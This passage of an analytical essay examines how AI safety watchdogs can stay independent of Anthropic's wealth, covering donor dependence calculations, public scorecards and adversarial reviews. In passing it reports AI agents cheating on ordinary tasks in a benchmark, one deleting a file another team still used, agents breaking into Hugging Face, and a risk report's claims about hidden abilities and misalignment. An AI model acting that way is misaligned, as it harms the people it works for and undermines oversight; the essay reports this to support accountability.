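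Staff donations are less independent of Anthropic than they look. When a longer-serving employee pledges a share to charity, Anthropic adds three more, and for newer staff it adds one. Canelakes cites a TechCrunch estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, to which Anthropic would add about $53 billion. On those figures, about 70% of the money in the staff programme would come from Anthropic, so a group that bars corporate donations but accepts staff gifts could still take mostly corporate money. Little of it has arrived yet, because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

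The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. On 26 October, Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the pledge at the latest private share price. At the price in November's public sale, it was worth $112 billion. The higher share price alone had added more than $30 billion in under a month. In its filing, Anthropic calls the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not settled who will get the money or when. That uncertainty can influence a group that hopes for a donation even before it receives any money.

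Giving away their stock would not end the founders' control either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a company that the founders own will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. So a group that takes a founder's money will still be judging a company that the donor helps to control.

Nobody has set this money aside for safety groups, and much of it may go to causes such as preventing malaria. But safety groups already receive money from early investors in Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away, according to Ben Smith's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). Coefficient made a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a safety group that OpenAI brought in to analyse how its AI agents broke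 into the developer site Hugging Face in July.

*One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that the couple moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025. The stake would now be worth billions. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit. The tax filings of the couple's main foundation, collected in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, show assets of $7.94 billion in June 2024, before the transfer. A group that Coefficient funds can't work out how far its budget depends on Anthropic without knowing which nonprofit holds the stake and whether that nonprofit pays for Coefficient's grants.

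Money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, poses a similar problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic named Tallinn as the lead investor in its first large funding round, in 2021. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)*, a database entry flagged as needing attention, lists $548,000 for METR in 2025 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with Tallinn as the source. METR confirms on its website that it receives money on the fund's recommendation, but doesn't give the amount or mention whether Tallinn still owns any of Anthropic.

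### What evaluators and watchdogs accept

METR has replaced its cap with a ban. In March 2026 it told Transformer that it took no money from AI companies, their executives or anyone it worked with directly on major decisions about risk, and that its practice was usually stricter. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of the leading AI companies. The phrase "at the direction of" matters because many employees keep the shares they have set aside for charity in donor-advised funds, where a charity holds the assets and makes the donation on the donor's advice. But METR also takes money from pooled funds, including Longview's. If an employee pays into a pool and its managers later choose METR, the employee has not obviously directed the gift.

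The ban does not cover free use of AI models. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens", the units in which companies charge for their models. Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, have supplied access and tokens. Barnes listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives. METR promises to disclose in its assessments any conflict it has not removed. A group with enough money could go further by paying the public price for released models and accepting free access only to models that are not for sale.

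The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, has a broader ban. Its *Finances* page names Anthropic among the AI companies whose donations the institute refuses, and rules out money from any government. The ban on government money matters when the common adversary is a government, because a group with a federal grant would risk losing it by defending Anthropic. METR accepts some public money, but it comes from the British government's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, neither of which answers to the US government.

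The institute can keep to its rules because the programmer Vitalik Buterin gave it a very large sum in 2021, part of which serves as an endowment. It spent $46.2 million in 2025 while doing little fundraising. It keeps Buterin, its largest donor, out of its decisions. Tallinn, who has also donated, is one of its five directors and follows the same conflict-of-interest policy as the others. The institute's statement about donations covers companies and governments but does not mention companies' employees.

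Transformer reports that Epoch AI, which tracks the abilities of AI systems, accepts money from large AI labs. Epoch AI says it takes no position on AI policy and does not lobby. That gives a lab less to gain by influencing it, though a lab still cares how its models score. Transformer's publisher, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, refuses money from the labs and their staff. In March, three AI safety nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI, had no published policy on donations from lab employees. They may well have turned such gifts down, but outsiders had no published rule to hold them to.

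Version 3 of the RSP promises outside reviews, which makes this a practical problem as well as one of appearances. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, observed soon afterwards that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Such a nonprofit could depend on Anthropic shareholders even if it owned no stock itself.

### A group with a $4 million budget

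A group can calculate this dependence if its funders tell it what they own. Suppose a watchdog that investigates one AI lab spends $4 million a year. A foundation with 70% of its assets in the lab's shares gives $2 million, the lab's employees give $400,000, and donors with no stake in the lab give the remaining $1.6 million.

Direct dependence is the share of the budget that comes from the lab and its staff:

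$400,000 ÷ $4,000,000 = 10%

For indirect dependence, the group multiplies each other funder's share of the budget by the share of that funder's assets held in the lab's stock, and adds up the results. Only the foundation counts in this case:

($2,000,000 ÷ $4,000,000) × 70% = 35%

The total is 45%. If the foundation gives in proportion to its assets and the employees in proportion to the share price, each 1% fall in the price would cut the group's budget by 0.45%. If the shares lost half their value, the foundation's grant would drop to $1.3 million and the staff gifts to $200,000. The group would lose $900,000, or 22.5% of its budget.

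Pressure from donors needs a separate measure because the foundation could cancel its whole $2 million over one report, not just the 70% that depends on the shares. With the staff gifts included, people who gain from the lab's success control 60% of the budget. The table shows how various changes would affect both measures if the budget stays at $4 million.

| Change | Direct | Indirect | Total | Budget controlled by people with a stake |
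|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 35% | 45% | 60% |
| A funder with no stake replaces half of the foundation's grant | 10% | 17.5% | 27.5% | 35% |
| A second foundation, with 60% of its assets in the lab, replaces half of the grant | 10% | 32.5% | 42.5% | 60% |
| The foundation sells shares until the lab is 20% of its assets | 10% | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Funders with no stake replace half of the grant and all the staff gifts | 0% | 17.5% | 17.5% | 25% |

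Adding a second foundation that also holds the lab's shares barely helps, even though the list of funders looks more diverse and no single funder can then withdraw half the budget. If the group's main foundation instead sells most of its shares, the group has much less to fear from a fall in the share price, but it still has one dominant funder. That foundation has less reason to protect the lab, though its officers may have friends there.

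These percentages can also change without any new grants. If the lab's shares triple in value while the foundation's other assets stay flat, the lab goes from 70% of the foundation's assets to 87.5%, and the group's total dependence rises to almost 54%. A calculation made before a year like Anthropic's may be badly out of date.

Free access belongs in the calculation too. Suppose the lab also supplies tokens that would cost $400,000 at the public price, bringing the group's resources to $4.4 million. Direct dependence rises to 18.2% and indirect dependence falls to 31.8%, for a total of 50%. A group that published only its cash donations would leave out the dependence created by free access.

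Few groups could do this today, because they don't know what their funders own. Each funder could solve that by reporting once a year what share of its assets is in each company the group investigates.

### Would refusing the money starve the field?

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Ben Smith that safety organisations like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", and that governments' AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff. Barnes said METR needs researchers whom AI companies would also like to hire, and that how many it can recruit depends partly on its fundraising. A ban on funding from lab wealth could leave a group with too few capable people to find problems, which would help a careless company as much as co-opting the group would.

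The objection is weaker for well-known groups. METR's donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, and it tightened its rules while still paying for more than 20 technical staff. A new group without METR's reputation would have more trouble attracting such donors. The Future of Life Institute gave $26.7 million to other charities in 2025, so some money for critics comes from outside the labs, but Coefficient's grant to Redwood alone was larger.

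Some people who have invested in AI labs also want tough critics. Moskovitz told the New York Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing". The couple's spokesman said they moved their stake into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling it. A group that relies on their money has little reason to think a harsh report on Anthropic would offend them.

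But donors who sincerely want criticism still choose which critics to pay. Karnofsky has argued for getting companies to do more to reduce risk in ways that don't slow them down. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which wants to halt the development of advanced AI. She has accused Coefficient of denying the group money "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Her group wanted a grant, and Coefficient may have judged its methods ineffective. Even so, if most large donors share Karnofsky's preference, groups that test models and draft safeguards will grow faster than those that want development to stop. The balance of the field would then shift even if no group changed its views, much as Chesapeake's money may have strengthened people who already favoured gas.

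Even when everyone means well, a group funded with an AI lab's shares depends on the share price. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes independent scrutiny as "becoming a derivative of frontier AI valuations". If a government attack halved Anthropic's value, groups that depended on its shares would lose income. Their staff would have a financial reason to hope that the attack failed, and to hesitate over findings that might also lower the share price.

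A donor can avoid most of this by selling the shares first and making one large, unconditional gift in cash. The group then has no renewal to worry about and no financial stake in the share price. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety* reports that in March 2026 Buterin publicly disagreed with the Future of Life Institute's political work and warned that large campaigns over AI safety could end in authoritarianism or a backlash. His gift to the institute had been unconditional, so he had no grant to withdraw. The drawback is that an endowed group can ignore a donor's good advice as easily as pressure.

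## Publish a scorecard that the ally cannot veto

A group that takes no money from a company still has to decide when to criticise it, and any time can seem like the wrong time while a government is attacking the company. A public scorecard lets the group make most of that decision in advance. The group publishes its criteria, applies them to the company's rivals as well, and commits to a publication date. If a bad score then comes out during a lawsuit, the group will not have picked that moment to attack the company.

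Fixing the criteria before a fight also stops the group from later adding a test just because it knows its ally will pass. Rating rivals on the same tests makes it harder for the government to misuse a company's poor grade, since the grade is weak proof that the company is dangerous if its competitors did worse. A set publication date makes any delay obvious. But a company can drop a safety policy the day after an edition comes out, so the group also needs a written rule for lowering scores between editions. The rule should specify what triggers a cut, who decides, how long the company has to reply and how it can win the points back.

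### The Corporate Equality Index

The Human Rights Campaign (HRC), which refused Disney's $5 million in 2022, has used a scorecard for much longer than any AI safety group. Since 2002, its foundation has rated how large American employers treat LGBTQ staff. The Human Rights Campaign Foundation's *State of the Workplace for LGBTQ+ Americans and Corporate Equality Index 2026* (2026) awards 50 of its 100 points for benefits, such as health insurance that treats same-sex partners equally, 25 for training and other workplace practices, 20 for outreach beyond the company, and 5 for a written ban on discrimination. Companies answer a survey and attach supporting documents, which HRC's staff review.

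HRC promises companies at least two survey cycles' notice before it significantly changes the criteria. In 2009, for example, it announced that from the 2012 edition a company could score 100 only if its health insurance covered medically necessary care for transgender staff. The share of rated employers with at least one such plan rose from 8% in 2009 to 91% in 2026. Laws and attitudes changed too, so HRC didn't cause the whole rise, but companies knew what they had to do and by when.

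In 2023 HRC lowered Anheuser-Busch's score between editions. On 1 April the transgender influencer Dylan Mulvaney posted a video promoting Bud Light, one of the company's beers, and conservatives called for a boycott. Two weeks later the chief executive said the company had "never intended to be part of a discussion that divides people", and did not defend Mulvaney.

Withers (2023) describes HRC's response in *‘A textbook example of what not to do’*. On 26 April HRC asked Anheuser-Busch to publicly support Mulvaney and transgender people, talk to its LGBTQ employees about their concerns, and train its executives. The company did not answer. On 9 May HRC suspended the company's score of 100, and with it the company's right to call itself one of the "Best Places to Work". Brewbound reports that the company had 90 days to respond before HRC would consider deducting points.

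HRC penalised Anheuser-Busch while two senators on the other side, Republicans Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, were investigating the company over the same promotion. The penalty gave the senators little to use, because HRC's complaint was that the company had given way to people who agreed with the senators. But ten days after the suspension, HRC had still heard nothing.

Under the 2026 edition's rules, HRC can deduct 5 to 25 points from a company for, among other things, abandoning its commitments to LGBTQ people under pressure from extremists. The deduction lasts for the current survey cycle and the next one unless the company responds to the community's concerns. A safety group could write a similar rule for AI companies that weaken a published safety commitment, and apply it whatever else was happening to the company.

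### When companies stopped answering

In 2024 conservative activists pressed well-known brands to leave the Corporate Equality Index, published by the Human Rights Campaign (HRC), and Walmart, Ford and Harley-Davidson were among those that agreed. According to Newsday, HRC rated them anyway, giving Harley-Davidson 10 points and Ford 75. McDonald's announced its withdrawal the day before the 2025 edition came out and still appeared in it with a score of 100.

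The federal government was harder for companies to resist. From 2025 it issued executive orders against diversity programmes and threatened to investigate companies that ran them. The number of Fortune 500 companies (the largest in the United States by revenue) that answered HRC's survey fell from 377 in the 2025 edition to 131 in the 2026 edition. HRC notes that many of the companies hold federal contracts. A contractor that kept answering the survey to keep its badge might put its government business at risk.

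HRC kept rating the companies that stopped taking part, but now labels their scores "unverified". It starts from a company's last survey and takes off points if public statements show the company has dropped a policy. In the 2026 edition, 376 Fortune 500 companies have ratings based on a current or past survey, with an average score of 88. Only 131 answered this time, so about 245 of the ratings depend on older answers.

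In *The Corporate Equality Scorecard Nobody Asked for Is Finally in Retreat*, an article from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Mendenhall (2026) describes two Alabama companies with unverified scores. Regions Financial had a 60, down from 100 in 2022, while Southern Company still had a 100 from earlier surveys. A job applicant can't tell from Southern Company's score whether the company still has the policies that earned it.

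HRC found "no declines across any criterion" among the companies that did report, but companies that had cut their policies had the most reason to stop reporting. Suppose 70 of 100 companies have a certain policy. If 40 companies stop reporting, including 25 of the 30 without the policy, the share of reporting companies that have it rises from 70% to 92% even though no company has changed anything. Unless HRC compared only companies that answered in both years, this effect could explain some of the improvement it reports.

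HRC goes further and argues that the data "do not indicate a rollback" of inclusion at work. But in its own survey of workers, 39% said their employer had reduced, renamed or ended at least one diversity practice in the past year. Renaming a programme may change nothing for staff, and David Glasgow, who directs a research centre on diversity at New York University, told the Associated Press at the start of 2025 that most companies were carrying on more quietly. However, he said this before most of the federal pressure.

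A rater that needs companies to take part also has a reason to make its tests easier. For years HRC's criteria grew stricter while more companies joined. But according to Mendenhall, a company now needs only one of four listed policies to get full marks for training, down from four of five. Mendenhall is a hostile critic who calls the index a "protection racket", but HRC's published criteria do require only one. HRC may have had other motives for the change, such as sparing companies a legal risk. Even with the easier requirement, perfect scores fell from 765 to 534.

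Asking companies to cooperate lets HRC see insurance documents and internal guidelines that no outsider could find on a website. But a government can then take away much of this evidence by frightening the companies, without acting against HRC itself.

### Rating Apple from public documents

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) avoided this problem in *Who Has Your Back?*, which rated how well technology companies protect users when the government asks for their data. EFF's experts read hundreds of pages of terms of service, privacy policies and similar documents, so a company could not escape a rating by ignoring a survey.

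iClarified's *EFF* (2013) reported that Apple earned one star out of six, partly because it gave the government data without a warrant and did not tell users. When Apple later published its first report on government requests, EFF immediately announced that this had earned it another star in the next edition. By May 2014 Apple had all six stars, and MacRumors' *EFF Report Highlights Apple's Efforts to Protect Consumer Data, Increase Transparency* (2014) quotes EFF calling the improvement "remarkable". The stars may have helped, but leaks about National Security Agency surveillance had also embarrassed the big technology companies between the two editions.

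Once most companies met the old standards, EFF raised them. *Who Has Your Back?* (2015) combined basic practices, such as requiring a warrant, into a single star. Other stars depended on newer tests, including whether a company publicly opposed back doors (deliberate weaknesses that let a government in). Apple earned all five stars. MacDailyNews (2015) quotes EFF commending Apple's "strong stance regarding user rights, transparency, and privacy", but five tests about government data could not support such broad praise.

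Eight months later, in February 2016, a federal court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused. In March EFF filed an amicus brief supporting Apple, arguing that forcing a company to write and sign code violates the First Amendment. The government dropped the case later that month after finding another way into the phone. EFF could support Apple on a principle it already held, because it had published its test on back doors before the dispute began and had applied it to Google, Microsoft and others as well.

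Apple's next rating, in 2017, fell to four stars out of five, which lemurtech attributes to a requirement that EFF had added. Apple World Today dates the previous five stars to 2016, but EFF counted 2015 as Apple's fifth year in the report and 2017 as its sixth, so it can't have rated Apple in 2016. The scorecard was therefore never tested during the fight, but a year later EFF did not give Apple an extra star for its most famous defence of its users.

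EFF also kept criticising Apple outside the scorecard. It had long objected to Apple's control over which apps iPhone owners could install. In 2021 it campaigned against Apple's plan to scan photos on customers' phones for images of child abuse, warning that this would create a back door. It had sided with Apple in 2016 on the same principle. Apple abandoned the scanning plan in 2022.

Public documents mostly show what a company promises, which may not be what it does. EFF's *Who Has Your Back?* (2017) also assessed only law and company policy, not technology such as encryption. A rating like this also can't cover the secret government orders that led EFF to leave the Global Network Initiative.

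### The AI Safety Index and the Pentagon dispute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using public evidence and a survey. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June. Five companies answered the survey. The other four still received grades, and one indicator records whether a company replied.

Seven outside experts each graded the domains they knew best. The institute averaged their grades for each domain and then averaged the six domains. Using outsiders matters because one of the institute's directors, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large funding round. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but it keeps their individual grades confidential. The table gives the overall results and three of the six domains.

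| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B− | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D− | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− (0.88) | C− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− (0.87) | C− | D− | F |
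| xAI | D | F (0.65) | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

Anthropic's overall grade was the same as in the previous edition, which Fortune (2025) covered more than two months before Hegseth's ultimatum. The new edition's introduction recounts Anthropic's refusal in the Pentagon dispute, and the current harms domain has a new indicator for military use. But the institute publishes grades only for whole domains, so outsiders can't tell whether the refusal raised or lowered Anthropic's score.

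The institute reports only criticism from the reviewers about military work. They objected to Anthropic's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran. When a journalist asked Amodei about the company's possible role in the strike, which reportedly killed about 120 children, he said he did not know how the military had used Claude. He added that the use did not break the company's limits because a human had made the final decision. The institute told Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards on military use and to reverse the change that version 3 of its RSP made to its pause commitment. It published all this while Anthropic was still fighting the government in court.

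A rough calculation shows how little one indicator should matter. Military use is one of nine indicators in one of six domains, so with equal weights it would make up 1/54 of the overall score. On the institute's scale, where a C is worth 2 points and an A is worth 4, a rise from C to A on military use would add:

2 ÷ 54 = 0.037 points

Anthropic needed another 0.04 to reach a B−, so even that jump would not have changed its grade. But reviewers can give more weight to whichever indicators in a domain they think matter most, so one who admired the refusal could count it heavily, and one appalled by the school strike could count that heavily instead. The institute also chose the military indicator for an edition that coincided with news of the dispute, so either side could suspect a motive. Applying the indicator to all nine companies only partly answers that suspicion.

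The index also comes out twice a year, so a change made in the summer can go ungraded until winter unless the institute acts between editions, as HRC did with Anheuser-Busch. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's RSP, for example, took effect on 8 July, five weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence.

### How credit for one brave act spreads

Reviewers who admire a company for one decision may judge it more kindly on everything else. In this invented example, a scorecard rates two AI labs from 0 to 10 on five criteria. Between editions, Lab A refuses a government demand to lift its limits on military use and suffers for it. It also drops a safety commitment. Nothing else changes at either lab.

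| Criterion | Lab A, last edition | Lab A now, on the evidence | Lab A now, with spillover | Lab B, both editions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on military use | 5 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Safety testing | 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Keeping its commitments | 6 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Openness about incidents | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 28 | 29 | 34 | 31 |

Scored on the evidence alone, Lab A gains four points for its refusal and loses three for the broken commitment, and Lab B stays ahead. With spillover, reviewers also add a point each for testing, whistleblowers and incidents, because a lab that stood up to the government seems trustworthy. They deduct only one point for the broken commitment, perhaps because they assume the lab had no choice. Together, these small adjustments add five points to Lab A's score and put it first.

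The group can prevent most of this by giving each criterion its own reviewers, who see only the evidence about it. It can also allow a score to change only when a reviewer cites new evidence about that criterion. Lab A did nothing new on testing, whistleblowers or incidents, so it would lose those three extra points. The reviewers will still have read the news, but they will have to justify any generous score in writing.

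A total score can hide a broken promise even when each domain is scored separately and correctly. Lab A's total rises from 28 to 29 in a period when it broke a safety promise, because the refusal adds more points than the broken promise removes. Readers learn much more from seeing 9 for military limits and 3 for commitments. The Future of Life Institute publishes its domain grades, but also an overall average, which is the easiest number to quote.

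### Testing the models themselves

A group can also rate what a company's products do, so that the ratings depend less on opinions about the company. On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that developers can't train on them, and promises to test each new release and publish every result.

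*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a benchmark that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model faces 25 scenarios, with five runs of each version. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 models in between 8.0% and 19.5%. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

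Given the margin of error, the figure for Opus 5.5 could be between 1.2% and 7.8%, so it clearly leads Grok but may not lead the best Gemini 4 model. The ranking also changes with the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

These scores measure whether an agent deletes the file, so the Pentagon dispute could hardly have affected them. For the same reason, the tracker can't show whether Anthropic weakened its safety policy, so a watchdog needs to check the company's conduct as well as its models.

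Gray Swan has a commercial tie to the companies it rates. It pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which it advertises as *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others, says outside evaluators who work inside AI companies should have no other significant business with those companies. Gray Swan's tracker doesn't require it to work inside a lab, so the letter doesn't strictly apply, but a lab that dislikes its score could still buy private evaluations from someone else.

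### Does a top grade advertise the company?

Anthropic's C+ is the best grade in the AI Safety Index, which can make it sound like praise. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* leads with the company's first place, although its headline adds that no company did better than a C+. Enterprise DNA, a business site, recommends the index to managers who are choosing an AI supplier. The first edition had the same problem. A magazine article quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024* put Anthropic at "the top of class" with a C.

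A company can also pull ahead without improving. Anthropic and OpenAI both had a C+ in winter 2025. By summer OpenAI had slipped to a C, leaving Anthropic alone at the top with an unchanged grade. A ranking like this makes it even easier for advocates who already support Anthropic against the Pentagon to treat "safer than its rivals" as "safe". eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades do not certify how safely any model performs.

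The argument for rankings is that companies dislike losing them. EFF's one-star rating gave Apple a reason to catch up with its competitors. A scorecard that nobody quotes puts no pressure on anyone. The institute also limits the damage by grading against absolute standards, so a company can't earn an A just by being the best of a weak group. Coverage doesn't have to flatter the winner either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the weakened commitments and mentioned Anthropic's first place further down.

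A group can encourage that kind of coverage by putting the ally's worst domain in the first line of its press release and refusing to license a badge. HRC was able to take its badge away from Anheuser-Busch, but until then the company could use the badge to advertise. The group could also drop the overall grade and list companies alphabetically with their domain grades. There would then be no overall winner to announce, though fewer journalists would probably report the results.

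## Commission reviews meant to find fault

A scorecard covers only what raters can learn from public documents, surveys and product tests. These don't show how closely Anthropic watches its own models at work, or what the private parts of its risk reports contain. An outside group needs the company's cooperation to find out, which gives the company several chances to influence the result. The terms of an adversarial review should remove as many of those chances as possible.

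### Who picks, who pays and who can delete

Anyone judging such a review should ask who picked the reviewer, who paid, what the reviewer could see, who could delete text, and whether a negative verdict had to be published.

A company that picks its own reviewer can avoid anyone known to be harsh, and then has no need to interfere with the review. If it also pays the reviewer, one who hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient. Reviewers who see only what the company wrote can check whether its reasoning is sound, but not whether its facts are true. A company may be justified in deleting trade secrets or details that would help an attacker from a review, but it can use the same right to remove whatever embarrasses it.

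The power to block publication does the most damage, because readers can't take into account a review they have never heard of. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, four of them negative, and blocks three of the negative ones. The public sees six favourable reviews and one negative, so the share of favourable reviews appears to be 86% instead of 60%.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that these terms matter comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Factories there with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions every year and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested whether different terms would make auditors report more honestly.

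The experiment ran for two years and covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked 233 of them at random for a new system, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their readings were.

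The old system produced false reports. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported 7% of plants as breaking the limit on particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which is where an auditor would put an invented number.

Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants' emissions of air and water pollutants also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and the worst polluters made most of the cuts. The regulator saved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations, so those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report.

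Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more truthfully on plants assigned to them than on plants that had hired them. This counts against the idea that Gujarat simply had dishonest auditors, and it suggests that choosing a reviewer of good character does not make up for bad terms of engagement.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. A group that adopted the central pool without the repeat inspections might get much less than the 80%.

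The result is also hard to transfer to AI. An engineer can measure the soot from a chimney a second time, but nobody has an equivalent instrument for the danger of an AI model. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and many auditors who could be assigned to them at random, whereas AI has only a handful of leading companies and few groups able to assess them. Finally, the regulator in Gujarat could punish a plant, but no one has to act on a bad review of an AI lab.

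The central pool would be the easiest part to copy. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, it acknowledged in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Until somebody sets up a pool, Anthropic will be paying its own evaluator, as Gujarat's factories paid their own auditors.

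### Two monitors of clothing factories

In the late 1990s, American students campaigned against the sweatshops that made clothing with their universities' logos. Two monitoring organisations came out of that period, and they disagreed about whether companies should help run such organisations.

Mark Anner, a labour researcher at Pennsylvania State University, writes in the Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Programs are No Substitute for Workers' Rights* that corporations and some moderate non-governmental groups set up the Fair Labor Association in 1999. Companies sit on its board alongside universities and non-governmental groups, and fund it through dues based on the size of their supply chains. Students, universities and labour experts founded the Worker Rights Consortium a year later. It keeps companies off its board and takes no money from them. It mostly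 investigates factories after workers complain, and publishes its findings.

Anner (2012), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Freedom of Association Rights*, examined 805 of the Association's factory audits from 2002 to 2010. He expected them to concentrate on pay, working hours and safety, because a brand that deals with these gains legitimacy and becomes a harder target for activists. A brand gains much less from protecting workers' rights to form an independent union, bargain and strike, and doing so takes some control away from its suppliers' managers. As he predicted, inspectors recorded far more violations concerning pay, hours and safety than violations concerning unions.

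Some of the factories were in China and Vietnam, where the law did not allow independent unions, so the low count for unions can't mean that the factories respected them. But part of the gap has an innocent explanation. An inspector can see a locked fire exit in one visit, while a worker who lost her job for organising is no longer in the building, and those who remain may be afraid to talk. Even an auditor with no ties to any company might miss her dismissal.

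A case in Honduras helps to separate the two explanations, because both monitors looked at the same factory. In 2008 the sportswear company Russell Athletic decided to close the factory, whose workers had recently formed a union. The Worker Rights Consortium concluded that hostility to the union was a significant reason. The Association's investigators at first accepted the company's explanation that demand had fallen. Students then pressed their universities to act, and Anner reports that more than 100 universities ended their contracts with Russell. In November 2009 the company agreed to open a new factory, rehire the workers and recognise their union. *Future of Fashion* (2019), by the labour rights group ILRF, lists the agreement with Russell's owner, Fruit of the Loom, as an example of a deal that workers can enforce.

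This is only one case, but the difficulty of detecting the problem can't explain why the monitors disagreed. The Consortium's finding was effective because the universities were large customers willing to leave.

Before Anner's study appeared, the Fair Labor Association had called audits "a very important due diligence tool" in its *2008 annual public report*, but said it was developing work "beyond monitoring". Under its new programme, brands, universities, factories and local communities would share responsibility for conditions, and local groups would help set priorities. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that an occasional inspection changes little, but it doesn't address the complaint that companies on the board affect what inspectors look for. Anner (2017) later found that programmes of this kind still had considerable trouble enforcing union rights.

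The Association could also point out that companies let it into many factories and would let a monitor they distrust into fewer. If workers mainly need shorter hours and safe wiring, wide coverage by a friendly monitor may help more of them than a few tough investigations. But company-friendly auditing has also failed on safety. *Responsibility Outsourced*, a harsh critique of the whole auditing industry, includes the case of Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Pakistan. Auditors certified the factory to the standard of another monitor, Social Accountability International, in August 2012, and a fire there killed more than 250 people the next month.

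An AI company may direct its reviewers in a similar way. It gains credibility when outsiders test its models for dangerous abilities. Having outsiders judge whether it should have kept its promise to stop training helps it much less, and that verdict would limit what its managers can do.

### METR's review of the August risk report

Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to publish risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has a section on misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The section makes eight claims, including that Anthropic's models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic already knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment did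 exist, Anthropic claims only that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR's own rules bar it from taking money from AI companies. Anthropic could have deleted any part of the review or stopped METR from publishing it, but did neither. METR made some small changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, but kept all its conclusions.

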